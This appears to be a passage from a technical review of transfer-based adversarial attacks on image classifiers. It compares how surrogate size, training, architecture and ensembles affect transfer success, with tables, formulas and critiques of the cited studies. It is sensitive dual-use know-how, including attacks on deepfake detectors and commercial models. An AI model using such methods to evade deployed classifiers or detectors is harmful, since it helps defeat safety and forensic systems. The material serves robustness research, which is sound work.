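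For classifying the gender of people in photographs, ResNet-50 was about two points worse as a surrogate than ResNet-18. This difference is substantial because the attacks caused errors on only about 6% of images on average. Mao and colleagues conclude that transfer does not steadily improve or worsen with depth and that a surrogate of intermediate depth can be best. They present this as a conflict with Demontis and colleagues' finding that simpler surrogates transfer better, but that study mostly varied regularization, while theirs varied the number of layers.

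### Accuracy and similarity of size

Larger networks in a family tend to make fewer mistakes, so if only accuracy mattered, they would usually be the better surrogates. To study accuracy and size together, Wu and colleagues attacked a VGG-19 with adversarial examples made on many ImageNet networks, and plotted each surrogate's error rate against its number of parameters. They left out other VGG networks because their similarity to the target would have given them an advantage. The best surrogates had low error and relatively few parameters, and success was much lower for those with either high error or many parameters. However, the plot mixes different architectures, so a compact design that transfers well for reasons other than its size would produce the same pattern.

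Wu's team argues that accurate networks must have similar decision boundaries, because they all approximate the true one. This could explain why LeNet was a poor surrogate, and perhaps why Mądry's wide network, with 95.2% accuracy, was a better one than the narrow network, with 92.7%. But the linear digit classifier was the best surrogate in its experiment despite probably being the least accurate, and Papernot's surrogate of the MetaMind service worked well with only 81.2% accuracy. Apparently, a surrogate needs to learn enough of the task to find directions that affect other networks, and beyond that, its accuracy matters less than the quality of its gradients.

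Similarity of size can explain why the best surrogate changes with the target, but not why attacks between two networks transfer better in one direction, because it is the same in both directions. In Wu's IGSM results, the larger ResNet was the better surrogate only against the larger DenseNet, and the larger DenseNet only against the larger ResNet. From ResNets to DenseNets, attacks between two small or two large networks succeeded 46.2% of the time on average, compared with 41.4% between a small network and a large one. From DenseNets to ResNets, the averages were 59.2% and 53.5%.

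Matching the surrogate's size to the target's therefore added about five points in these comparisons. That is less than the 14 points by which a small ResNet surrogate beat a large one, on average, against the two VGG networks, but it is enough to reverse the ranking of two surrogates that are otherwise close. Among Mądry's adversarially trained networks, matching sizes added about eight points against either target.

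## Surveys of many models and of how the surrogate was trained

Researchers can compare far more networks by downloading trained ones than by training their own. Surveys of downloaded networks show that some families make much better surrogates than others, but they can't isolate the effect of size because the networks also differ in accuracy, input resolution and training. Training the same architecture differently has changed a surrogate's success rate by more than 70 percentage points.

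### Eighteen ImageNet networks

The survey that led Su and colleagues to prefer one-step attacks covered seven families of ImageNet networks. The networks had between 0.5 million and 144 million parameters, and their accuracy on clean images ranged from 41.5% to 82.7%.

VGG-16 and VGG-19 were clearly the best surrogates for every attack, targeted or untargeted. Most other networks transferred well only within their own family. At the largest I-FGSM budget, transfer between ResNets of different depths and between DenseNets was close to 100%, but transfer to other families could be much lower. Su's team point out that an attacker could therefore identify a hidden model's family by checking which surrogates' examples fool it.

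Accuracy doesn't explain VGG's lead as a surrogate. The largest MobileNet and Inception-v1 classify 70.9% and 69.8% of images correctly, almost the same as VGG-19's 71.1%, and neither stood out. Size is harder to rule out, since the VGG networks are the two largest in the survey, but NASNet, the next largest with 89 million parameters, did not stand out either.

The three MobileNets differ in both network width and input resolution, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two. The smallest has a quarter of the standard width and takes images 128 pixels wide, the next has half the width and takes 160 pixels, and the largest has the full width and takes 224. The 306 pairs also provide less evidence than 306 independent pairs would, because they come from 18 networks, each trained once. The result about VGG is based on two very similar networks.

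The survey also measured the smallest change per pixel that a white-box attack needs to force a randomly chosen class. For the networks that were most robust for their accuracy, this was roughly

d = [2.9 ln(error) + 6.2] × 10⁻²

on a scale of 0 to 1, where "error" is the share of clean images that the network gets wrong. The formula gives 0.026 for VGG-16 and 0.011 for NASNet, so the more accurate network is the more sensitive one. Su and colleagues fitted the line to only six networks, and the others fall below it. One small and inaccurate MobileNet was also among the most vulnerable. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper networks were slightly more robust, which agrees with the controlled experiments on size, but differences between families were larger.

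### The disagreement over VGG

Wu and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their tests, VGG surrogates were the weakest against ResNets and DenseNets. Their rule is to prefer surrogates with low error and few parameters. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters and an error of 28.5%, so by that rule it should have been one of the worst surrogates in the survey by Su and colleagues.

Wu's version of VGG had batch normalization, which rescales each unit's output to a standard mean and spread during training. Su's team used the original 2014 version, which predates the technique. The team suggests that VGG transfers well because later networks developed from its plain convolutional layers. Batch normalization leaves those layers in place, so if both results are right, plain layers alone are not enough for good transfer. Batch normalization may change the gradients in a way that harms transfer,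 but neither study compared the same network with and without it.

The two studies also chose images differently. Wu and colleagues kept only images that every network classified correctly, while Su and colleagues excluded only those that the surrogate misclassified and so counted a target's ordinary mistakes as transfers. Those mistakes can't easily explain VGG's lead, because they should have raised VGG's score less than the scores of more accurate surrogates. The images that VGG classifies correctly are probably easier on average, so targets should misclassify fewer of them.

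Differences in input size are a more plausible explanation. When two networks took images of different sizes, Su's team cropped the adversarial image or added a white border, because stretching or shrinking it weakened the attack. VGG normally takes images 224 pixels wide and Inception-v3 takes 299, so images built on VGG had a white border when tested on Inception-v3, and the border may cause mistakes by itself. However, images built on VGG-16 also transferred very well to Inception-v2, which normally takes 224 pixels and needs no border, while transfer in the other direction was poor. DenseNets also normally take 224 pixels, but they did not show the same advantage.

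The remaining difference is the perturbation budget. Wu's team allowed changes of 15 on the 0 to 255 scale, while Su's I-FGSM results use about 26 to 77. VGG's gradients might stay useful over longer distances than those of other networks, but no one has established this or any other explanation. A test would need both versions of VGG, the same targets and images, and a range of budgets.

Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to Choose Your Best Allies for a Transferable Attack?*, studied 48 models. They compared attacks by the size of the perturbation each needs, because a success rate measured at a single perturbation size can mislead. They found that an attacker who picks a surrogate at random may do far worse than one who uses no surrogate and queries the target repeatedly. Their method chooses among surrogates using a few queries to the target.

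### Slightly robust surrogates

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, kept the surrogate's architecture fixed and varied only its adversarial training. All their ImageNet surrogates were ResNet-50s, each trained to resist perturbations up to a set Euclidean length, from 0 (ordinary training) to 5. They ran an iterative attack with momentum for 300 steps and counted it as successful only if the target model predicted one particular wrong class.

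The table shows success rates at a budget of 16/255. CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with written descriptions, so its training differed from the surrogate's in both data and purpose.

| Surrogate's training budget | Xception | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9% | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 77.2% | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 56.1% | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

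A training budget of 0.1, spread evenly over an ImageNet image, changes each coordinate by only about 0.07 on the 0 to 255 scale. The attack's perturbation can have a length of up to 24, more than 200 times the training budget. The surrogate is therefore still easy to fool with the attacker's budget, and its training has removed only its weaknesses to very small perturbations.

Springer and colleagues propose that fragile features differ most between networks. An attack on an ordinary surrogate uses its perturbation budget on them, while an attack on a slightly robust one has to change features that other networks also use. With much more adversarial training, the surrogate ignores many fragile features that ordinary targets rely on, so the attack no longer disturbs those features and transfer falls.

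They tested this by altering one image until the surrogate's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to a second, unrelated image, then comparing the target's responses to the two images. They used 9,900 pairs for each surrogate. For Xception, the average cosine between the responses rose from 0.46 with an ordinary surrogate to 0.59 with a training budget of 0.1, then fell to 0.40 with a budget of 5. For ViT, it rose from 0.07 to 0.21, then fell to 0.09. Attack success peaked at roughly the same training budgets. This supports the idea of shared features, but the test is itself a transfer attack on an earlier layer, so it describes the pattern in more detail without fully explaining it.

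The best training budget was about 0.1 for every convolutional target and higher for the transformer targets. Ordinary surrogates had almost no success against targets that were adversarially trained with a budget of 3, and success rose substantially with the surrogate's robustness.

### Smoothness against alignment

Zhang and colleagues attribute the peak to a trade-off between smoothness and gradient alignment, the two surrogate properties that predicted transfer in their experiments. Adversarial training improves smoothness but harms gradient alignment.

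If the loss is at a minimum at an image, its gradient there is zero, so nearby the loss rises only through curvature. If σ is the largest curvature in any direction, the worst rise within a Euclidean distance ε is about ½σε². Adversarial training penalizes this rise and so reduces σ. With σ = 8, the penalty is 0.04 at a training budget of 0.1 and 1.0 at a budget of 0.5, so a larger budget penalizes curvature much more. Measured curvature dropped steeply at small training budgets and then levelled off because little was left to remove, while alignment with ordinary targets kept falling. Transfer therefore improved at first and then got worse as the budget grew.

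They attribute the loss of alignment to how adversarial training changes the data. Many adversarial images lie off the surface of natural images, so a network trained on them learns from a different distribution than its target did. If this is right, other ways of altering the training data should also reduce alignment. They tested several that people commonly use to improve accuracy. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels, and label smoothing moves some of the correct class's probability to the other classes.

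The table gives the success of PGD on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, averaged over three training runs. Every surrogate was a ResNet-18.

| Surrogate's training | Success against VGG-16 | Success against DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 93.0% |
| Adversarial | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| Label smoothing, strongest setting | 46.8% | 63.4% |
| Mixup, strongest setting | 27.6% | 40.7% |
| CutMix, strongest setting | 15.7% | 22.6% |
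| Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) | 94.1% | 99.6% |
| SAM with a penalty on input sensitivity | 96.6% | 99.9% |

Mixup and CutMix reduce transfer by much more than most of the differences between small and large surrogates in the controlled experiments. Gradient alignment changed as expected. Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing lowered the cosine similarity between the ResNet-18's gradients and those of an ordinary VGG-16 from 0.141 to between 0.035 and 0.047, while SAM, which does not alter the data, raised it to 0.196.

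If changing the training data makes the networks' gradients less aligned, training both networks on the same altered data should align them again. When the surrogate and target both used mixup, the cosine similarity between their gradients was 0.160, compared with 0.038 when only the target used it. With CutMix the figures were 0.064 and 0.056, so sharing the altered data hardly helped. The hypothesis therefore fits the mixup results well but leaves much of CutMix's effect unexplained.

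Smoothness and alignment together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success among surrogates, depending on the dataset, target and budget. Adding the surrogate's accuracy and the attack's success on the surrogate improved the fit only slightly. Each dataset's surrogates shared one architecture, so these figures don't show the effect of size. They suggest another reason to distrust surveys of downloaded networks, because newer networks are often trained with newer methods. Label smoothing, for instance, was introduced with Inception-v3, after the VGG networks. It might have contributed to VGG's lead over the later Inceptions, although it would not explain a lead over networks trained without it.

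### Early stopping and flat minima

A fully trained network may also be a worse surrogate than the same network earlier in training. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs (passes through the training data) and attacked nine other networks with BIM examples built after every epoch. Transfer was best between epochs 51 and 55 for all nine targets and then declined.

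Earlier researchers proposed that networks learn robust features first and fragile ones later, so stopping early leaves a slightly robust surrogate. Gubri and colleagues tested this with two datasets that Ilyas and colleagues had altered, one to retain mainly robust features and the other mainly fragile ones. If the hypothesis were right, transfer from a surrogate that learns only fragile features should keep improving as it learns them. Instead, transfer from the surrogates trained on each dataset rose and then fell, as it did for a surrogate trained on ordinary images. The same early-stopped surrogate was also the best against targets trained on either altered dataset.

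The standard schedule divides the learning rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100, and the best surrogates appeared just after the first cut, which suggested that the learning rate was responsible. When the researchers moved a single cut to epoch 75, 100 or 125, the peak in transfer moved with it. With no cut, transfer levelled off without a peak.

Sharpness, which is how steeply the training loss can rise when the weights shift slightly, dropped at the same moments. It is different from curvature with respect to the image. As training continued after each cut, sharpness slowly increased and transfer decreased. Gubri's team picture training as first bouncing between the walls of a valley, then descending to its floor, and finally falling into a narrow hole where the network's representation is too specific to transfer.

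They tested this by training surrogates with SAM to avoid the narrow minima of the loss, using an unusually large neighbourhood around the weights. These surrogates transferred up to 47 points better than early-stopped ones and no longer needed early stopping. Their accuracy on clean images was similar to that of ordinary networks, so the improvement in transfer did not come from better classification.

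It is less clear how flatness in the weights helps an attack on the image. SAM smooths the loss with respect to the image less than a direct penalty does, but Zhang and colleagues found that it aligned the surrogate's gradient better with those of networks trained in almost every other way. Flat minima may therefore help mainly by bringing the surrogate's gradient closer to the directions that networks share.

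### Robust surrogates against many targets

Awad and colleagues tested whether adversarially trained surrogates have an advantage across many architectures. They chose four small architectures as surrogates and eight mostly larger ones as targets from their set of 36, and used an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. Their attack was momentum integrated gradients, an iterative method that combines gradients from 20 versions of the image, ranging from nearly black to full brightness. The perturbation budget was 16/255. The figures are the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 images.

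| Target's training | No attack | Ordinary surrogates | Adversarially trained surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Adversarial | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

Against ordinary targets, adversarial training improved the surrogate in 27 of the 32 pairs, but by only 6.3 points on average. Ordinary surrogates were better by 3.5 to 8.6 points for three pairs within a family: DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201, EfficientNet-B0 to B7, and ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base. Closely related networks probably share fragile features that adversarial training removes.

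This design never reverses the sizes of surrogate and target. One target, MobileNetV3-Large, has slightly fewer parameters (5.5 million) than two of the surrogates, but no pair of networks was tested in both directions. The results for targets show how comparing downloaded networks can mislead about whether large targets are harder to fool. Under attacks from ordinary surrogates, the ordinary MobileNetV3-Large lost 76% of its accuracy, while the ordinary EfficientNetV2-L, with 119 million parameters, lost only 39%. Awad's team had downloaded both of these networks. They trained the adversarial versions themselves, using the same settings for both, and those versions lost 26% and 27%. Either the original training methods had caused most of the gap, or adversarial training had removed it.

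*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* reports a larger comparison, with conflicting results for ordinary targets. It averaged target error over nine attacks and used published defended models, most of them adversarially trained. For each kind of target, the last column gives the result for the best of three defended surrogates.

| Targets | No attack | Ordinary surrogates | Best defended surrogate |
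|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 6.0% | 77.4% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.7% |

The two studies agree that defended surrogates work better against defended targets. Their results for ordinary targets probably conflict because they used different perturbation budgets. Awad and colleagues trained their surrogates to resist changes of 2/255 and attacked with 16/255, so the attack could easily fool them. The other study attacked with 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, the standard budgets for testing the defended models it used. An attack that barely fools its own surrogate is unlikely to fool other models. This would also explain why slightly robust surrogates do well and why they do worse with further training.

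The same study found that more robust defended surrogates did not transfer better, but it tested only ten CIFAR-10 surrogates, one from each tenth of the robustness ranking. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its transfer success was between −0.5 and 0.5 for all nine attacks. Ten surrogates are too few to establish that robustness doesn't matter, because a correlation of 0.5 from ten points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.86. The surrogates also came from different research groups and had different architectures, which could hide an effect that is visible when one architecture is trained with increasing budgets, as in the ResNet-50 experiments.

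### Convolutional networks and transformers

Transfer between convolutional networks and transformers is usually weaker than transfer within either group. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, for example, ViT-Base was a far better surrogate than ResNet-50 against other transformers. The individual results of Awad and colleagues give both directions, and also show how the surrogate's training changes them. These are the average losses of accuracy for ordinary targets:

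| Surrogate and target | Ordinary surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional to convolutional | 50 points | 55 points |
| Convolutional to ViT-Base | 31 points | 49 points |
| ViT-Tiny to convolutional | 36 points | 43 points |
| ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base | 50 points | 44 points |

With ordinary surrogates, attacks lose between 14 and 19 points when they cross between the groups. Adversarial training of the surrogate removes most of this loss for attacks on ViT-Base, which agrees with the large gains that Springer and colleagues saw against ViT and CLIP. Only one transformer served as a surrogate and one as a target, so these results are weak evidence about transformers in general. The attack was also designed to work across architectures, and plain PGD would probably transfer less well.

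Neither study separates the effect of architecture from that of pretraining. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) separates them using 60 trained detectors of manipulated face images, one for each combination of six backbones (the main network, without its final classifying layer), two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. Three backbones were convolutional and three were transformers, and each was pretrained on either ImageNet classification or face recognition.

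They compared pairs of detectors that shared one property with pairs that did not, holding the other properties fixed. They used two attacks, both with a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack, a standard collection that includes a version of PGD, had an average success rate of 7.2% on other detectors. A Carlini–Wagner attack that averages its gradient over random rotations, shifts and changes of scale had an average success rate of 19.5%. The table shows how much each shared property added to the success rate.

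| Property shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | Averaged Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 points | 13.5 points |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 points | 21.3 points |
| Training images | 3.2 points | 19.0 points |
| Architecture group (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 points | 7.1 points |

All eight effects were statistically significant. Sharing a broad group mattered much less than sharing the exact backbone, and less than sharing the same pretraining. Some of the weak transfer between convolutional networks and transformers in other studies may therefore reflect differences in pretraining. CLIP, for example, differs from an ImageNet ResNet in pretraining as well as architecture.

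The ranking of the effects changed with the attack. Mamede and colleagues suggest that a shared backbone gives two detectors similar local geometry, while shared data gives them similar representations, and that each attack exploits one of these similarities more than the other. Gradient averaging would produce this pattern if it removes details that depend on the backbone and keeps directions that come from the data. The attacks also differ in their loss functions and in the level of confidence they target for the surrogate's wrong prediction, so averaging may not be the cause.

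The researchers found no reliable difference in success between attacks from transformers to convolutional networks and attacks in the opposite direction. With AutoAttack, attacks from transformers to convolutional networks were 2.3 points less successful, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple tests. With the other attack, they were 0.9 points more successful. Across the 60 detectors, success depended on how well the surrogate matched the target, and neither architecture group was a better source of attacks in general. The researchers trained each detector only once and did not vary size within a backbone.

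## Attacking several surrogate models at once

An attacker with several surrogates can build one adversarial example against all of them. Transfer usually improves with more surrogates, though each new one tends to add less than the one before. The gain depends on how much the surrogates' errors differ, which helps explain why variance sometimes seems to help transfer and sometimes to harm it.

### What averaging cancels

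The simplest ensemble attack averages the surrogates' losses, so its gradient is the average of their gradients. As with averaging over shifted copies of an image, the part of the gradient that all models share survives, while each model's own random part partly cancels. With a shared part of length 1 and a random part of length b in each model, averaging T independent surrogates reduces the random part to about b/√T. If the target's gradient has the same structure, its alignment with the average is

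R = 1/√(1 + b²/T) × 1/√(1 + b²)

The first factor is the cosine between the averaged gradient and the shared direction, which approaches 1 as T grows. The second depends only on the target, so adding surrogates can't change it. These are the values for b = 3:

| Surrogates | Cosine with shared direction | Cosine with target's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
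| 64 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.32 |

Real gradients can be much noisier. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found an average cosine of only about 0.006 between the gradients of ImageNet surrogates, which corresponds to a b of nearly 13. At that noise level, alignment would still be rising quickly at 20 surrogates, but the paper's success rates had begun to level off by then. Success can level off before alignment does because it can't exceed 100%.

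Some of what is specific to each model comes from chance in training. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two surrogates with the same architecture, training data and attack settings but different random starting weights, and found noticeable differences in how well their adversarial examples transferred. Averaging over retrained copies could remove this kind of noise, but not errors that all the copies share and the target lacks.

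### Variance within a surrogate and between surrogates

Adding surrogates helps less when they share errors that the target does not make. Suppose that b is 3, but half of the squared length of each surrogate's own part is common to the whole ensemble and absent from the target. Twenty surrogates then reach a cosine of 0.42 with the direction that the target shares, instead of 0.83, and no number of surrogates can exceed 0.43. Replacing some of them with models that make different errors raises this limit.

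Instability within each surrogate has the opposite effect, because it makes b larger. Ten independent surrogates reach a cosine of 0.95 if b is 1 but only 0.73 if b is 3, in which case reaching 0.95 would take 90 surrogates. This fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that surrogates with low loss variance transfer better. The claim that "higher variance" aids transfer therefore makes sense for differences between surrogates that averaging can cancel, but not for the instability of a single surrogate.

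An attacker can also make an ensemble by altering a single network. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reviews one such method, large geometric vicinity, which trains a network further at a high learning rate and attacks the resulting copies in random order. Zhang and colleagues found that one surrogate trained with sharpness-aware minimization and a penalty on input sensitivity could outperform such an ensemble built from an ordinary network, so many copies of a poor surrogate don't necessarily make up for its faults.

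### Splitting the error into vulnerability and diversity

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, measure transfer by an adversarial example's average loss over a whole population of models. They define the transferability error as the gap between this average and the highest average that any permitted image could reach. For a squared loss, the average splits exactly into two terms:

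average loss = (mean output − correct label)² + variance of the outputs

They call the first term vulnerability and the second diversity. Raising either one, with the other fixed, reduces the transferability error.

However, a higher loss does not always mean that more models are fooled. Suppose the correct label is 1 and a negative output counts as a wrong answer. Two models that both output −0.5 have a vulnerability of 2.25 and no diversity. If they instead output 0.2 and −1.2, vulnerability stays the same and diversity rises to 0.49, but the first model now gives the right answer. The variance also covers the models the attacker might face, not just the chosen surrogates, so the equation alone doesn't show that an attacker should pick diverse surrogates.

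Their second result, an upper bound on the error, bears more directly on that choice. The bound falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N as the number of surrogates, N, increases. It is also lower when the surrogates have smaller weights and when their parameters are less dependent on one another. If dependence grows quickly enough as the attacker adds surrogates, the bound stops falling. The bound can be very loose for deep networks because it multiplies the sizes of all the layers' weights together.

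To test the theory, Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on each of three datasets and used them to attack a ResNet-18. Attacks that used more surrogates, up to 18 at once, succeeded more often on all three datasets. But they added fully connected networks first and convolutional ones later, so the surrogates also became more like the target as their number grew.

The diversity term was only about a tenth of the loss during an attack, and about a hundredth of the vulnerability term when surrogates were added on CIFAR-10. Differences between the surrogates' gradients may still matter, because averaging over different gradients may be what raises vulnerability.

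### How success grows with the number of surrogates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied much larger ensembles in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. Their theorem assumes the attacker draws T surrogates independently from a population of models. It compares the adversarial image that works best on those T surrogates with the one that works best on the whole population. As T grows, the distance between the two images shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and the gap in loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

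For cross-entropy, the expected gap in loss is about D/(2T), where D is the number of input coordinates and T is the number of surrogates. With 150,528 coordinates and 64 surrogates, the gap is about 1,176, but losses in the experiments were usually between 0 and 10. The theorem therefore describes far larger ensembles than the ones Liu and colleagues tested. Its proof also assumes that the best image lies inside the perturbation budget, whereas sign attacks push many pixels to the edge. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their surrogates were not independent draws and treat the theorem as motivation for the experiments.

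They collected 64 pretrained classifiers, ranging from AlexNet to vision transformers, and attacked seven others with randomly chosen ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. Each attack tried to make the target choose a particular wrong class, using 40 steps and a budget of 8/255. The success rate roughly followed

success = α log T + C

Each doubling of the ensemble therefore adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If one surrogate succeeds 10% of the time and each doubling adds 10 points, 64 surrogates reach 70%, and the last 32 together add only as much as the second one did. The slope α depended on the target's architecture, while C also varied with the chosen class and the attack's settings.

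The relation is approximate. The fits typically miss by 5 or 6 percentage points, judging by their mean squared errors, and results from small ensembles depended heavily on which surrogates were in them. The line must also flatten before success reaches 100%. Untargeted attacks reached that plateau so quickly that Liu and colleagues had to reduce the budget to 2/255 to see a trend. They describe the target's loss as falling exponentially with T, but they fit straight lines to the loss against log T, which is a much slower decline.

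The gain from adding surrogates also depends on the attack method. The main experiments used an attack that targets weaknesses common to all the surrogates and averages gradients over copies of the image with altered frequencies. When Liu and colleagues used momentum with plain averaging instead, success grew more slowly, and the averaged gradient shrank towards zero as they added models. They attribute this to conflicts between the surrogates' gradients. However, noise cancelling out in the average would also cause some shrinkage, and a smaller gradient doesn't shrink the attack's step, because the momentum attack rescales each gradient and then uses only the signs. In Yang and colleagues' untargeted tests at a budget of 16, plain averaging still gained about 20 points between 4 and 20 surrogates.

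Other studies also found that adding surrogates improves transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) found that every method it tested improved when the ensemble grew from 4 to 6 to 8 surrogates, though the larger ensembles also contained more kinds of network. Liu and colleagues and *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) both report that adding surrogates raised success against deployed commercial models.

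### Which differences between surrogates matter

Attacks built on a large ensemble can still often fail against a type of model that the ensemble barely includes. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) built targeted attacks on 20 equally weighted surrogates, 19 of them convolutional. The first attempt had a 54% success rate against VGG-19, which had two close relatives in the ensemble, but only 18% against a large vision transformer. The 2026 review likewise found that ensemble attacks were consistently strong against convolutional networks but more variable against transformers.

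Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, compared differences in architecture with differences in training. They started from five pretrained networks. Three had been trained normally (two convolutional networks and one transformer) and two adversarially (one of each kind). They trained each network for another 40 epochs, usually at a high learning rate, and saved a copy after every epoch, giving 200 surrogates.

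Their attack takes one step per surrogate. After an initial period, each step searches for the small change that most weakens the adversarial image against that surrogate, then computes the gradient at this worst point. This favours flat regions, where the image still works after a small shift. They motivate the method with an upper bound on the target's loss that combines flatness with the mismatch between surrogates and targets. With so many input coordinates and only 200 surrogates, one term of the bound is far above the largest possible loss, so the bound can't guarantee that the attack succeeds.

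The variety of surrogates seems to have mattered more than flatness. Averaged over 31 targets at a budget of 4/255, a ten-step momentum attack on the five pretrained networks succeeded 30.1% of the time. Using all 200 surrogates without searching for flat regions gave 43.6%, and adding that search gave 46.1%. The attacks on the larger ensemble also took 200 steps instead of ten, but extra steps did not improve the momentum attack on the pretrained networks.

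They then removed all the surrogates of one kind and measured success against targets of that kind.

| Surrogates removed | Success with all surrogates | Success after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 80.3% | 47.8% |
| Ordinary transformer | 42.6% | 35.2% |
| Adversarially trained convolutional | 24.9% | 23.7% |
| Adversarially trained transformer | 20.2% | 16.6% |

The first row somewhat overstates the importance of convolutional surrogates, because it removes two of the five original networks while each of the other rows removes one. Among networks with the same kind of training, removing one architecture family usually weakened attacks on the other family as well. But removing surrogates with one kind of training, ordinary or adversarial, had little effect on attacks against targets with the other kind.

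Zheng and colleagues conclude that training strategies create more distinct vulnerabilities than architecture families do, and they advise attackers with few surrogates to vary the training strategy before the architecture. This agrees with the earlier evidence that defended surrogates work better against defended targets. The evidence from adversarially trained targets is weaker than it looks, though, because no attack succeeded often against them. The 20 attacks in the main comparison had average success rates of 11.9% to 20.2% against the adversarially trained transformers, and some of those successes may be mistakes the targets would also make on clean images.

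### Several surrogates or one larger one

Each added surrogate increases the computation an attack needs. Cai and colleagues took about 2.4 seconds to build one adversarial image with 4 surrogates and 18 seconds with 20. An ensemble's advantage over a single model may therefore come partly from the extra computation.

Yang and colleagues held the computation fixed and varied only the number of different surrogates. They had 20 pretrained networks but used 4 at each of ten steps, either the same 4 throughout or a new random selection each time. Random selection would use about 18 of the 20 networks over the ten steps. The table shows the average success of a momentum attack against eight targets.

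| Surrogates used at each step | Success | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| The same 4 | 72.6% | 1 |
| 4 chosen at random from 20 | 88.4% | 1 |
| All 20 | 93.2% | 5 |

Rotating the surrogates gave more than three-quarters of the gain from using all 20, with no extra computation per step. In a smaller test against four defended targets, attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time with three fixed surrogates, 35.1% with three chosen at each step from a set of four, and 35.2% with all four together. Momentum carries gradients over from earlier steps, so the attack can average over surrogates it never uses together. Rotation helped less when the attack already computed gradients at many nearby points. For one such attack, it raised success only from 92.9% to 95.9%, although there was also less room for improvement.

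None of these experiments compares an ensemble with one larger surrogate at equal compute. In the simple model above, averaging four independent surrogates halves the length of the part that the target doesn't share. To match them, a single network that uses as much compute as all four would need an unshared part half as long, relative to the shared part, as each of theirs. Wu and colleagues' results make that seem unlikely for a network that is only deeper. A wider network might come closer, because Mądry and colleagues' wide ResNet was a better surrogate than the narrow one under ordinary training.
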